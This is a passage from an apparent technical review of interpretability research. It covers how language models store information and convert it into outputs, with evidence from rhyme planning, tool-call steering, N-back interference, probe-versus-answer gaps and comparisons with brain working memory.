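Ma and Rui found the same pattern when they repeated their comparison with steering vectors instead of patching. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time between layers 30 and 40, but it had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

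Differences between the tests may help explain the conflicting results on backward planning. Maar and colleagues found that the words of the second line led toward its rhyme in all the models they tested, including Qwen3, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of this in the Qwen3 family. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and steered the model toward the new rhyme as it finished the couplet. This supplied the rhyme so directly that the preceding words may have made little difference, even if they were well chosen. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding sound features also missed some, which would weaken the steering.

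Both results fit a model that looks up the rhyme partway through the second line. The last few words could then lead to the rhyme, as Maar and colleagues found, even if the model had not planned the line around it from the start.

Nainani and colleagues' definition of planning includes only features that directly promote a later word, so the plan must already be close to an output-ready form. The definition could miss cases where a model holds the sound of a rhyme and chooses the word later, as Gemma2 9B seems to do, even if that sound shapes the whole line.

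The carrot line may also favour planning for a specific word. Few words rhyme with "grab it", so a model needs to have "rabbit" or "habit" in mind before the end of the next line, whereas it can often find a rhyme for "night" at the last moment. Nainani and colleagues used the same carrot line with a small model and found no planning, so a difficult rhyme is not enough by itself. Testing several models on both easy and difficult rhymes would help separate the effect of the rhyme from that of the model.

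### Moves in games

Researchers have also looked for prepared actions in networks that play games. Nainani and colleagues describe a 2024 study of Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that plays chess. The study found that the network represented the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting each player's move as one turn. They also describe a 2025 study of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The network's hidden states encoded the sequence of pushes that would solve the puzzle.

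These two examples show that a neural network can represent several future actions at once, but neither network is a language model, and both learned a game where looking ahead is directly useful. Othello-GPT is closer to a language model, but the experiments on it concerned only the next move.

### Deciding to call a tool

Language models act mainly through tool calls. The model writes the name of an outside program, such as one that looks up the weather, and the inputs that program needs. Other software then runs the program. A tool call is a sequence of tokens, so researchers can look for it in the hidden states before the model writes the first token.

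*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes on six models predicted whether a question required a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random question that needs a tool above a random one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. A question counted as needing a tool if the model got it wrong without one. The probes may therefore detect difficult questions, and they don't show that the model has prepared a call.

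*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) provides causal evidence that a single direction in the hidden states influences whether a model calls a tool. In five models, adding more or less of this direction moved the share of requests that led to a tool call from near 0% to near 100%. In Qwen3-4B, the share reached 82%. Setting the amount of the direction in the hidden states to a fixed value also changed the decision, but over a smaller range. Adding a large amount of the direction may have effects that the direction does not have on ordinary inputs.

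### Choosing which tool to call

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied which tool a model chooses. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the hidden states at the end of two or three example requests. To move the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they added part of the difference between the two averages to the hidden state at the end of a new request:

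*h* steered = *h* + 0.7 × (average for *b* − average for *a*).

In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 possible pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs. Random vectors of the same length switched the call in no more than three pairs.

These results come from steering at the last layer, where a change can affect only the first token the model writes. Four of the tools had names beginning with "get". Steering from the weather tool to the news tool, for example, raised the score of "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then completed the name of the weather tool. Because of such overlaps, steering could switch at most 165 of the 210 pairs (79%), so the best models came close to the limit.

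A change at the last layer might only raise the score of a tool's name. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore built a second direction from the tool names' rows in the unembedding and compared it with the difference between the averages at different depths in three models. The unembedding direction switched at least as many calls near the last layer, but fewer in the middle layers. When they removed the part of the difference between the averages that lined up with the unembedding, most of its effect remained.

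In the middle layers, then, the information that determined the tool was largely outside the directions that the unembedding uses, so later layers had to turn it into support for a tool's name. This is good evidence of a conversion, although it comes from changing the hidden states rather than tracing how the conversion happens. The researchers also used activation patching to find a few attention heads and feed-forward layers that carried part of the choice in two of the models. These would be natural places to look for the conversion.

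The averages may represent the topic of a request as well as a prepared action. A separate program that saw only the text of the request could identify the right tool about as well as one that used the hidden states. Some models without instruction training also encoded which tool was right, even though they were poor at writing the call. If two averages differ mainly in topic, adding the difference may make the model treat a weather question as a news question.

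To check whether topic alone explained the steering results, Wu, Wang and colleagues tested airline tools that all share one topic. Steering between them worked in 52% of pairs for Gemma 3 4B and 44% for Qwen 3 4B, so topic is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the method often failed to separate close alternatives. It never switched between sending an email and sending a message, and on a set of real finance and other services it usually selected the right category but the exact service in only about a third of cases.

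There is less reason to think that models prepare the rest of a tool call before they begin it. Steering Gemma 3 4B to answer "What is the weather in Tokyo?" with a search also changed the details of the call, from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo". Writing the new tool's name into the text without steering produced similar changes, so the model can work out the details after it has written the name. Attempts to steer those details directly failed.

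## Why can a model hold the right information and still answer wrongly?

Most of the models in Ma and Rui's rhyme study stored the rhyme at the newline without using it there, but they could still rhyme by attending back to the rhyming word. Cases where a model holds the right information but answers wrongly are a better test of whether conversion is a separate step, because if it is, it should sometimes fail while the information remains.

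### The N-back task

Psychologists use the N-back task to test working memory, the short-term holding of information for use in a task. People see a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. With N = 2, the series T K T R K works like this:

| Place | Letter | Letter two places earlier | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | none | No match |
| 2 | K | none | No match |
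| 3 | T | T | Match |
| 4 | R | K | No match |
| 5 | K | T | No match |

The last K is a lure, a letter that repeats an earlier one at the wrong distance, here three places back. Someone who remembers the earlier K but not its place will wrongly answer "match".

Gong gave this task to 15 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained three solved series and then a test series of 24 letters. The correct answer followed every earlier letter, so a model's mistakes could not affect its later answers. Gong measured a model's preference for "match" as the log-probability of "match" minus the log-probability of "no match", and used separate series to choose the cut-off between the two answers.

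Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how far apart a model's responses to matches and non-matches lie, in units of their spread. The usual formula is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of matches that the model calls matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it calls matches. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. *d′* is *z*(hit rate) minus *z*(false-alarm rate), so guessing gives 0. With 81% hits and 23% false alarms, *d′* is 0.88 − (−0.74) = 1.62.

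The median *d′* fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Most false alarms were on lures. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures that were one place off, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

In the n-back task, a model must say whether the current letter matches the one N places back. Forgetting can't explain its errors, because a transformer's stored entries never change and attention can reach all of them. Transformers can also learn the task. Gong trained small ones on it from scratch, and those with one attention layer got worse as N grew. With two layers, a residual stream and learned position codes, *d′*, which measures how well a model distinguishes matches from non-matches, stayed above 6 at every N up to 6. The first layer can copy the earlier letter to the current position, and the second can then compare the two.

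Some models may not follow the instructions. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) attributed part of the gap between weaker and stronger models to how well they understood the task and kept to it. Gong checked whether each model's answers fitted a different value of N better, and found that they did in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models with N at 4 or more.

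### Finding the letter and misreading it

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, suggested that attention is the cause, because a head that cannot concentrate its attention on one place also reads the neighbouring letters.

Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) proposed interference as an explanation in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. They found that models encode several items in overlapping representations and must suppress the irrelevant ones to recall the right one. Suppressing information about the items' content improved performance. The conference version is titled *In-context superposition*.

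Both accounts predict confusion between neighbouring letters, so Gong examined the models' internal activity on trials they got wrong. On missed matches, the five most important heads usually gave the target letter's line at least as much attention as either neighbouring line. They attended elsewhere on a median of 16% of misses at N = 2 and 7% at N = 3. On 27–43% of misses, the heads' outputs pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

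Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, is an exception to the pattern in these medians. In that model, the heads attended elsewhere on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Disabling the top heads does it little harm, so other heads may find the target. But the attention evidence is weak for the only model above 7 billion parameters.

Lures gave a different pattern. On more than 90% of lure false alarms, the heads attended more to a neighbouring line than to the target. A head that searches for the current letter should do this, because the lure line contains that letter. To reject the lure, the model also has to use how far back the repeated letter is.

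Gong trained linear probes on the hidden state at the current letter to separate matches from lures. AUC, called AUROC in the tool-call studies, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. At N = 2, the median AUC was 1.00 for the probe at its best depth and 0.63 for the model's own preference. At N = 3, the figures were 0.98 and 0.58.

The probe also correctly classified a median of 95% of the lures that a model had wrongly called matches at N = 2. It performed at chance on the input embedding, which contains only the current letter, so the layers must have added the information about distance. That information was strongest in the middle layers and faded toward the output.

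### Removing the competing letters

To test the two accounts causally, Gong averaged the hidden states for each of the 20 letters in the task. The differences among these averages span 19 directions, which encode a letter's identity. At every layer, Gong then halved the component along these directions in the hidden state of every earlier item except the target letter. For comparison, Gong also sharpened the attention of the three most important heads, so that they focused more on their highest-scoring positions.

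| Change to the model | Median change in *d′* |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of three heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the identity of the competing letters | +0.60 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target letter's identity instead | −1.54 |

Halving the encoded identity of the competing letters raised *d′* in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. With this change, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher at N = 3 (3.38) than it did at N = 2 without it (2.42). Gong also repeated a version of Xiong and colleagues' intervention, which removes a single direction, and found a median gain of 0.11.

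Gong explains the larger gain with a simple linear model of the decision. Let *S* be the amount by which a true match raises the decision score. Competing letters shift the gap between matches and non-matches by *β*, which is negative when lures push non-matches toward "match". They also add variance *σ_D*², and everything else adds *σ_z*². Removing a fraction *α* of the competing content gives

*d′* = (*S* + (1 − *α*)*β*) / √((1 − *α*)²*σ_D*² + *σ_z*²).

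Suppose *S* = 3, *β* = −1, *σ_D*² = 3 and *σ_z*² = 1. Then *d′* rises from 1.0 to 1.89 when half the competing content is removed. The formula predicts that removing all of it would help more, but in the experiment, removing all of it helped less than removing half (+0.46). Gong's model does not explain this result.

On this account, the signal *S* is already in a format that affects the decision, but the competing letters outweigh it, so the error does not come from a failed conversion. The heads' attention matters little because many other heads and layers also write competing letters into the same state.

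However, the intervention does part of the task for the model, because Gong had to know which letter was the target in order to spare it. Blurring every other letter would help even a model that ignores distance and answers "match" whenever the current letter appeared recently, because it would blur the lure. The real models improved in this way, with median false alarms falling from 23% to 9% while hits hardly changed (81% to 83%). The experiment therefore shows that competing letters cause many of the errors, but it doesn't explain why the distance that the probe detects has so little influence on the answer.

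Gong's paper is also a single-author preprint from October 2026. It covers one family of tasks, which use artificial series of letters, and models that are small by current standards.

### Interference in longer lists

Experiments with less artificial material produce similar errors. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to the same items and asked only for the final values. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, extended this design to 39 models and also asked for the first values. The value for a category such as "visual art" might start as "impressionism" and later change to "baroque".

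In Chattaraj and Raj's tests, models gave the latest value correctly 94% of the time when each category had three values. With 300 values per category, accuracy fell to 3% for the latest value but only to 25% for the first. When models got the latest value wrong, 56% of their errors were earlier values from the same category and only 0.2% were values that had never appeared, so they were choosing the wrong stored item rather than inventing one. But the tests measured only the models' answers, which can't show whether the right value was in an unusable format or the model chose a competing value over it.

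In another experiment, changing the prompt recovered items that a model had failed to recall. *Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in LLMs* reports that after a model elaborated on one of several related items, its recall of the others dropped by 11 percentage points in Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 in the 72-billion-parameter version. Asking the model to list every item by name reversed almost all of the loss. Attention in late layers to the original items fell instead of recovering, so the model may have retrieved them in another way.

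### When a probe does better than the answer

Other studies compare what a probe can read from a model with the model's answers to questions of fact or logic. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David et al., 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model's internal scores rank the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model almost never produces it, even over many attempts.

A model can hold the right information and still answer wrongly because its output is biased toward one answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's "yes" logit minus its "no" logit did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.89, because the difference was usually larger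 for valid conclusions. But it was above zero even for invalid ones, so the model still answered "yes". Moving the cut-off above zero, without changing the model, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

In that model, then, most of the information had already reached the output in a usable form. The probe's remaining advantage shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Villuri and colleagues suggest comparing the two scores whenever a model's answers are uninformative:

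| AUC of the probe | AUC of the logit difference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The cut-off is in the wrong place |
| High | Near 0.5 | The output does not read the information |
| Low | Low | No linear probe can find the information |

Errors on the N-back task are mostly the second case. The models' own preference reached an AUC of only 0.63, while the probe reached 1.00. A misplaced cut-off can't explain that gap, because AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off. But the test can't show whether the information is in a form the output can't use or whether competing signals outweigh it, since both lower the AUC of the logits.

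*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers detected only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. Subtracting the two figures may overstate the gap, because a detection rate, unlike an AUROC, depends on a cut-off. The paper also reports that intervening on the model's internal states could not correct the errors.

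In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 56.7% of the time and the first probe was right 76.3% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the two scored almost the same (85.0% and 85.2%), so the gap is not large on all multiple-choice questions.

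They then changed the hidden state so that the second probe's scores matched the first's. Leaving out constant terms, the change was

*h* patched = *h* + *W_P*(*W_P*ᵀ*W_P*)⁻¹(*W_K*ᵀ*h* − *W_P*ᵀ*h*),

where the columns of *W_K* are the directions for the correct option and those of *W_P* are the directions for the model's choice. In the two-axis example, this amounts to copying the colour from axis 1 to axis 2 by hand. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose to 73.5%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 58.8% to 64.1%. The directions for the model's choice were still 65–70° from those that the unembedding uses for the answer symbols, so later layers had to turn the altered choice into a token.

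This shows that the model can act on the right answer once researchers write it in the right place. It's less clear that the answer came from the model's own information, because a probe trained on correct answers can also learn patterns in the questions. On BBQ, a test for social bias, "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the questions. Llama chose that option 13–27% of the time, and the probe chose it 38–51% of the time. This may be partly because the probe learned from its labels how often that option is correct.

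When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from their logic questions, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82. This means that much of its success came from features of the conclusions themselves, such as how plausible they sounded. When a true and a false conclusion used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. The models had therefore done some of the logical reasoning, though less than the overall AUC suggests.

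Training can also help a model use information that a probe can decode. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) studied questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Probes could often recover the right answer when models got it wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned the models both to answer such questions and to make a probe on their hidden states more accurate. Most of the models answered more accurately than after ordinary fine-tuning. This result links better internal information to better answers, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so it doesn't show why the original models failed to use the information they had.

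### Unread, outweighed or never used

The N-back results fit three explanations. The model may hold the distance to the repeated letter in a format that it sometimes fails to convert. The distance may already be in a usable format but be outweighed by the competing letters, which is closest to Gong's reading. Or the probe may have found a distinction that the model computes for some other purpose, such as tracking word order, and never uses in this task.

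*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studies models whose hidden states contain accurate beliefs about a game but whose moves don't use them. It argues that the last possibility, that the moves depend on a different representation from the one the probe reads, is not a real alternative but one way conversion from belief to action fails. This is reasonable if "conversion" means any use of available information. But under that definition every unused signal is a failed conversion, even one that no later component has ever read, so the argument can't show that a separate conversion step exists.

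Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing the distance instead of the letters. They would first find the directions that distinguish a repeat two places back from one three places back. On trials the model gets right, they would swap this information between a match and a lure with the same current letter. On lures the model gets wrong, they would strengthen the information along its existing directions. The explanations predict different results:

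| Explanation | Swapping the distance on correct trials | Strengthening the distance on wrong trials |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion sometimes fails | Changes the answer | Has little effect |
| Competing letters outweigh the distance | Changes the answer | Corrects many errors |
| The model never uses the distance here | Has no effect | Has no effect |

Park and colleagues wrote the correct answer directly into the directions that control the output. Doing so here would not distinguish between these three explanations, because it should correct errors under all of them. The test would also need the usual controls for subspace patches.

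Gong's results suggest that the explanation may differ between models. At N = 2, the preferences of the two smallest GPT-2 models separated matches from lures no better than chance (0.49 and 0.48), as expected if these models never used the distance. Qwen2.5-14B's preference reached 0.81, so the distance probably had some influence on its answers, and its errors are more likely to come from interference or an occasional failure to convert it.

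## How far does the comparison with the brain hold?

The N-back task comes from psychology, and the idea of reformatting comes from brain imaging. Both rely on assumptions about memory that may not apply to a transformer, so results that look the same in a brain and a model can mean different things.

### Holding a memory or rereading it

To remember where a dot appeared in an eye-movement experiment, a brain has to sustain neural activity after the dot disappears, because nothing on the screen shows its position again. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe how loops between brain areas sustain this activity, and note that these loops are largely absent from transformers.

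In brain research, a drifting memory can look like a shift toward the planned gaze. A transformer's stored keys and values never change, so it does not have to sustain them, and a similar shift in a model must have another cause.

It also removes a reason to convert information early. A brain may benefit from putting a memory into a simpler form that survives a delay, but a transformer can keep the original and extract what it needs later. If a transformer converts early anyway, it is more likely because it would have too little computation later, as in the artificial task where models computed each sine in advance.

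The contrast would be smaller if part of human working memory were passive. *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory* (Wan, Menendez and Postle) describes a proposal that the brain can keep an item in the strengths of its connections, without ongoing activity. Such storage would be more like stored keys and values, but researchers still dispute whether these traces contribute to working memory.

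### Seconds, layers and positions

A transformer has no direct equivalent of a 12-second delay. Researchers instead compare changes in the brain over seconds with changes across a transformer's layers or token positions.

V1 contains the same neurons at 3 seconds and at 10, with largely the same connections to other areas. If the memory of a location moves to different neurons, an area that reads only the first group can no longer read it. In a transformer, each layer has its own weights, so layer 20 can learn to read whatever directions layer 19 writes, even if layer 5 reads different ones. Drift in the format across layers may therefore not affect what the model can use, whereas the same drift over seconds could matter a great deal in a brain.

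Dehaene and Naccache think a model's depth could still substitute for time, because successive layers can carry out successive steps of a calculation. They cite work suggesting that a transformer's layers are equivalent to a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly. This equivalence fits the middle layers best, since models mostly keep working when researchers swap neighbouring middle layers.

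Positions also resemble a delay because distracting material can come between a piece of information and its use. Dehaene and Naccache suggested adapting trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns that one event predicts another after a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed a version in which sequences that start with "violin" always end with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary tests, removing the J-space made Claude worse at completing sequences with longer gaps but not those with no gap.

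The stored entry for "violin" does not fade over the gap, but a longer gap adds words that could compete with it. This result could therefore reflect interference, as in the N-back task, rather than anything like sustaining a memory.

### No route back down

Brain areas send signals in both directions, and Li and Curtis thought the late activity in V1 might be feedback from higher areas. In one forward pass of a transformer, information can move only up through the layers or forward to later positions.

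Suppose layer 40 at position 9 represents "rabbit" as a coming rhyme. Attention can carry this information to layer 41 at position 10, but not to layer 5 at position 10. It can reach layer 5 only if the model writes a token that reveals the rhyme and then takes that token as input. Dehaene and Naccache accept that writing text gives the model a loop of this kind. The loop is narrow because each step sends only one token back to the first layer.

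Within a single pass, a transformer's later layers cannot send feedback to earlier ones. This makes a model easier to interpret, because researchers can rule out feedback as an explanation for what they find in an early layer. But if the line in V1 comes from feedback, a transformer cannot reproduce that process in a single pass. A conversion between early and late layers would be more like a signal travelling from visual cortex to higher areas than like a change within V1.

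### One vocabulary for input and output

In the brain experiments, seeing and responding involved different areas, so Henderson and colleagues could look for a planned button press in motor cortex. A language model has no separate motor system. It reads and writes tokens from the same vocabulary, using the same residual stream throughout.

Some models use one matrix for both the embedding and the unembedding. In such a model, the embedding of "orange" can raise the logit of "orange" before any layer has changed it. A hidden state may therefore look closer to the output only because it is closer to the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary.

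The J-lens has this problem by design. It defines its directions by their effect on later words, as Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long explain in another commentary in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It therefore describes every state in words, whether the model has just read a word, is reasoning with it or is about to write it.

One way around this is to give the model a word it must use but not write. Dehaene and Naccache report an experiment in which Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked it to name either the implied concept or something else from the same category. They then removed the concept's J-lens vector from either the early or the late layers of the workspace.

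Removing the concept from the late layers made Claude less likely to write "France" whether it was told to name the concept or avoid it, as expected if those layers carried the word it was about to write. Removing the concept from the early layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude fail to avoid it about five times as often. The design resembles the Look and Avoid tasks that Jonikaitis and colleagues gave to monkeys, where the remembered cue was the same but the required response differed.

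These results separate a concept the model uses from a word it is ready to produce, but they don't show that the concept turns into the word. If the late copy depended entirely on the early one, removing the early one should have prevented naming too. It didn't, so Claude must have had another source for "France", perhaps in the layers between the two copies or outside the J-space.

### What the instruments can measure

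An fMRI voxel combines the activity of many neurons. Suppose one neuron in a voxel fires 10 more spikes per second for a dot on the left and 10 fewer for a dot on the right, while its neighbour does the opposite. Each neuron's firing rate depends on the dot's location, but their average is the same for both locations. Researchers studying a language model would have the two corresponding activations separately and could change either one to see the effect.

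An apparent difference between a brain and a model may come from how each is measured. Wan and colleagues raise this possibility for EEG, which mixes signals from across the scalp and could hide differences between brain areas. Researchers could test this by averaging a model's activity in groups, adding noise, and checking whether the same analysis still finds the conversion to an output-ready form. If it doesn't, failing to find the conversion in a brain is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen there.

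### Gating in a small transformer

Despite these differences, training can give a transformer a mechanism that resembles one in theories of human working memory. The theories describe circuits that link the frontal cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of deeper brain structures. In models of these circuits, an input gate controls what enters memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls which stored item influences the response.

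Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks*, used a text version of a task designed to require both gates. The model keeps track of two registers, each holding one symbol. At each step, it says whether a new symbol matches the one in the named register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. If it is "ignore", the register stays the same. Suppose register 0 starts with A and register 1 with B:

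| Instruction | Register | New symbol | Symbol already held | Correct answer | Symbol held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | C | A | Different | C |
| Ignore | 1 | D | B | Different | B |
| Store | 0 | C | C | Same | C |
| Store | 1 | D | B | Different | D |

The last answer is "different" even though D has already appeared with register 1, because the model had to ignore it.

The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each and no feed-forward layers. In the model the researchers studied most closely, the first layer gathered each step's instruction, register and symbol into the hidden state at the symbol's position. The second layer attended mainly to the step that had last updated the relevant register. Steps marked "store" received 86.8% of its attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%.

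Traylor and colleagues used path patching to test the keys and queries separately. When they replaced the keys of a stored step with those it would have had under an "ignore" instruction, attention moved away from that step, and the answer changed as predicted in every test. When they changed only the register in the query, attention moved to the step for the other register. They therefore compare the keys to input gates and the queries to output gates.

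The comparison with an input gate is loose. In the brain models, a closed gate keeps an item out of memory. The transformer still stores the ignored D, but the key keeps the second layer from reading it, so the gate controls access to the symbol rather than its storage.

Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) extended the study under the same title and found that the attention mechanism alone was not enough to produce gates. When each register had its own set of symbols and the ignored symbols also had their own set, the models learned neither gate. When the ignored symbols came from the registers' sets, the models learned to distinguish "store" from "ignore" but did not learn an output gate.

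Models trained on the full task, with 5% of the symbols held out from each register, reached 99.7% accuracy on unseen pairings of symbols and registers. Models trained on the two easier versions reached 88.6% and 77.2%. The gates therefore appeared when the task required them, and the models with gates were more accurate on new combinations.

Adding a third register lowered accuracy to about 95%, although the transformer could still access every earlier symbol. Training first on two registers helped. Soni and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people's working memory is limited partly because learning to manage several items is hard, not only because storage runs out.

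This evidence comes from very small models trained on one artificial task. Traylor and colleagues call transformers "obviously bad models of human sequence processing" because they can attend to any earlier part of the input. The task also involves no planned action, such as an eye movement, so the results support a comparison with how brains manage memory but not with how they turn memory into action.

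### Why recurrent networks may be closer

A recurrent network has one hidden state and updates it at every step with the same weights. Earlier information survives only if the network carries it forward, so it does have to sustain a memory through time.

Wan and colleagues trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks with built-in gates, on a 2-back task with gratings in six orientations. Two empty steps after each grating represented a delay. The researchers compared ten networks, each with 60 hidden units, to EEG recordings from 42 people doing a similar task. The networks were correct more than 99.5% of the time, and the people 86.1%.

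When a grating appears, the network compares it with the grating from two places earlier. The new grating is then irrelevant to the next comparison but necessary for the one after that. Wan and colleagues call a remembered grating "prioritized" when the network will use it in the next comparison and "unprioritized" before that.

They found the plane that best separated the remembered gratings in each state, and another plane that captured the decision between "match" and "no match". For two planes with axes *u*₁, *u*₂ and *v*₁, *v*₂, they defined the angle as

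*θ* = arccos(|*u*₁ · *v*₁| × |*u*₂ · *v*₂|).

| Planes compared | Recurrent networks | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Unprioritized memory and decision | 81° | 82° |
| Prioritized memory and decision | 35° | 83° |
| Unprioritized and prioritized memory | 84° | 77° |

Multiplying the cosines makes these angles larger than those between the individual axes. If both pairs of axes are 60° apart, the product is 0.25 and *θ* is about 76°. A *θ* of 35° corresponds to about 25° for each pair. Noisy estimates of two planes in 60 dimensions would also tend to give a large angle, so the EEG results are weaker evidence of separation than they appear.

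In the networks, a waiting memory was almost perpendicular to the decision, so it was unlikely to affect the current answer. It moved much closer to the decision's plane when it was needed for the next comparison. The arrangement of the gratings also reversed, so one on the left of the plane moved to the right. The EEG data showed a change between the two memory states, but did not show the reversal or the closer alignment with the decision.

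Changing the format of stored information over time has a clear purpose in the recurrent networks. The same output weights read the hidden state at every step, so information stored along the directions they read can affect an answer too early. In a transformer, the unembedding reads only the final layer, so an intermediate layer can hold information along those directions as long as later layers remove it before the final layer is read.

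This makes recurrent networks a better model of how a memory can persist and change within one group of neurons, though they still differ greatly from a brain. Wan and colleagues did not intend their networks to simulate one, and they point out that the networks have no separate control regions like the prefrontal cortex. Each grating also went through the same roles in the same order, so the networks never had to change priorities unexpectedly. The researchers also did not alter the hidden states to test whether the rotation was necessary for the answer.

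### The same errors from different mechanisms

People and models can make the same mistake for different reasons. In the N-back task, a person might accept a lure because they recognize the letter but have forgotten its position. In a transformer, letters don't fade, but competing letters can outweigh the right one. Longer pauses between letters could help show whether forgetting or competition causes the mistake in people, but they would not affect a transformer, which receives no pauses between tokens.

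Even two copies of the same architecture can solve a task differently. In *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024), GPT-2 reads a text version of a decision task from neuroscience. Each prompt gives evidence about motion and colour, and a cue at the start determines which one matters. Lin fine-tuned one copy pretrained on ordinary English and trained another from random weights. The second needed ten times as many examples to perform as well as the first.

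Lin then disabled attention heads one at a time. The copy previously trained on language relied more on heads in later layers, while only the loss of first-layer heads seriously affected the other. Removing single heads gives a rough picture of a mechanism, and Lin used only one task, but the two copies clearly depended on different parts of the network.

Traylor and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained their gating model 20 times from different random starting weights. Every copy got at least 94% of the answers right, but some scored as low as 49% on the tests for gates. If two transformers can be similarly accurate without sharing a mechanism, similar accuracy can't establish that a transformer and a person share one.

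### What two workspace theorists accept and dispute

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the global neuronal workspace theory, the theory of consciousness that Gurnee and colleagues drew on in the J-space paper.

They accept several parallels with Claude. The J-space holds information that the model can report, its capacity is limited, many parts of the network read from it and write to it, and different tasks can use the same representation. They also agree that routine processing mostly happens outside it. They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but raise doubts about four features:

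| Feature | Brain | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into the workspace | Sudden and all-or-none, about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus | Not shown in the first analyses |
| Capacity | Usually 3 or 4 items in working memory | About 25 concepts |
| What carries the information | Neurons with long connections, according to the theory | Directions in units that also carry other information |
| What sustains it | Loops between brain areas | No loops within a forward pass |

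During its exchanges with Dehaene and Naccache, Anthropic's team did further work that partly answered the first two doubts. Early layers represented ambiguous input as ambiguous, but the J-space soon represented only one possibility. Many of the 25 concepts also overlapped, leaving about six coherent ideas across the layers. Dehaene and Naccache are still unsure whether the capacity limits resemble those of people.

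The other two differences remain. Dehaene and Naccache consider the lack of dedicated neurons largely irrelevant to whether a machine can be conscious, but treat the missing loops as a key difference. The loops also matter more for reformatting, because they let the brain hold and change a memory without new input.

Butlin and colleagues are more cautious about calling the J-space a workspace. They distinguish between a set of representations that a model can report and use flexibly, a unified stream of such representations, and a full global workspace, which would also connect specialised modules and send the same information to all of them. They find strong evidence for the first but want more for the other two. They also note that scientists still dispute whether the human brain fits global workspace theory.

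Workspace theory concerns which information becomes widely available, and information can be available to many systems without being in the format of any particular response. So even if a model had a full workspace, that would not show that it converts memories into a form suited to an action. The J-space results support a comparison with flexible access to information more directly than one with the change in V1.

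### Testing the methods on a known machine

Much research on language models uses methods common in neuroscience, such as decoding, disabling parts and measuring subspaces. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a simulated computer chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I. Three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, served as the chip's "behavior" (Science News, *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*).

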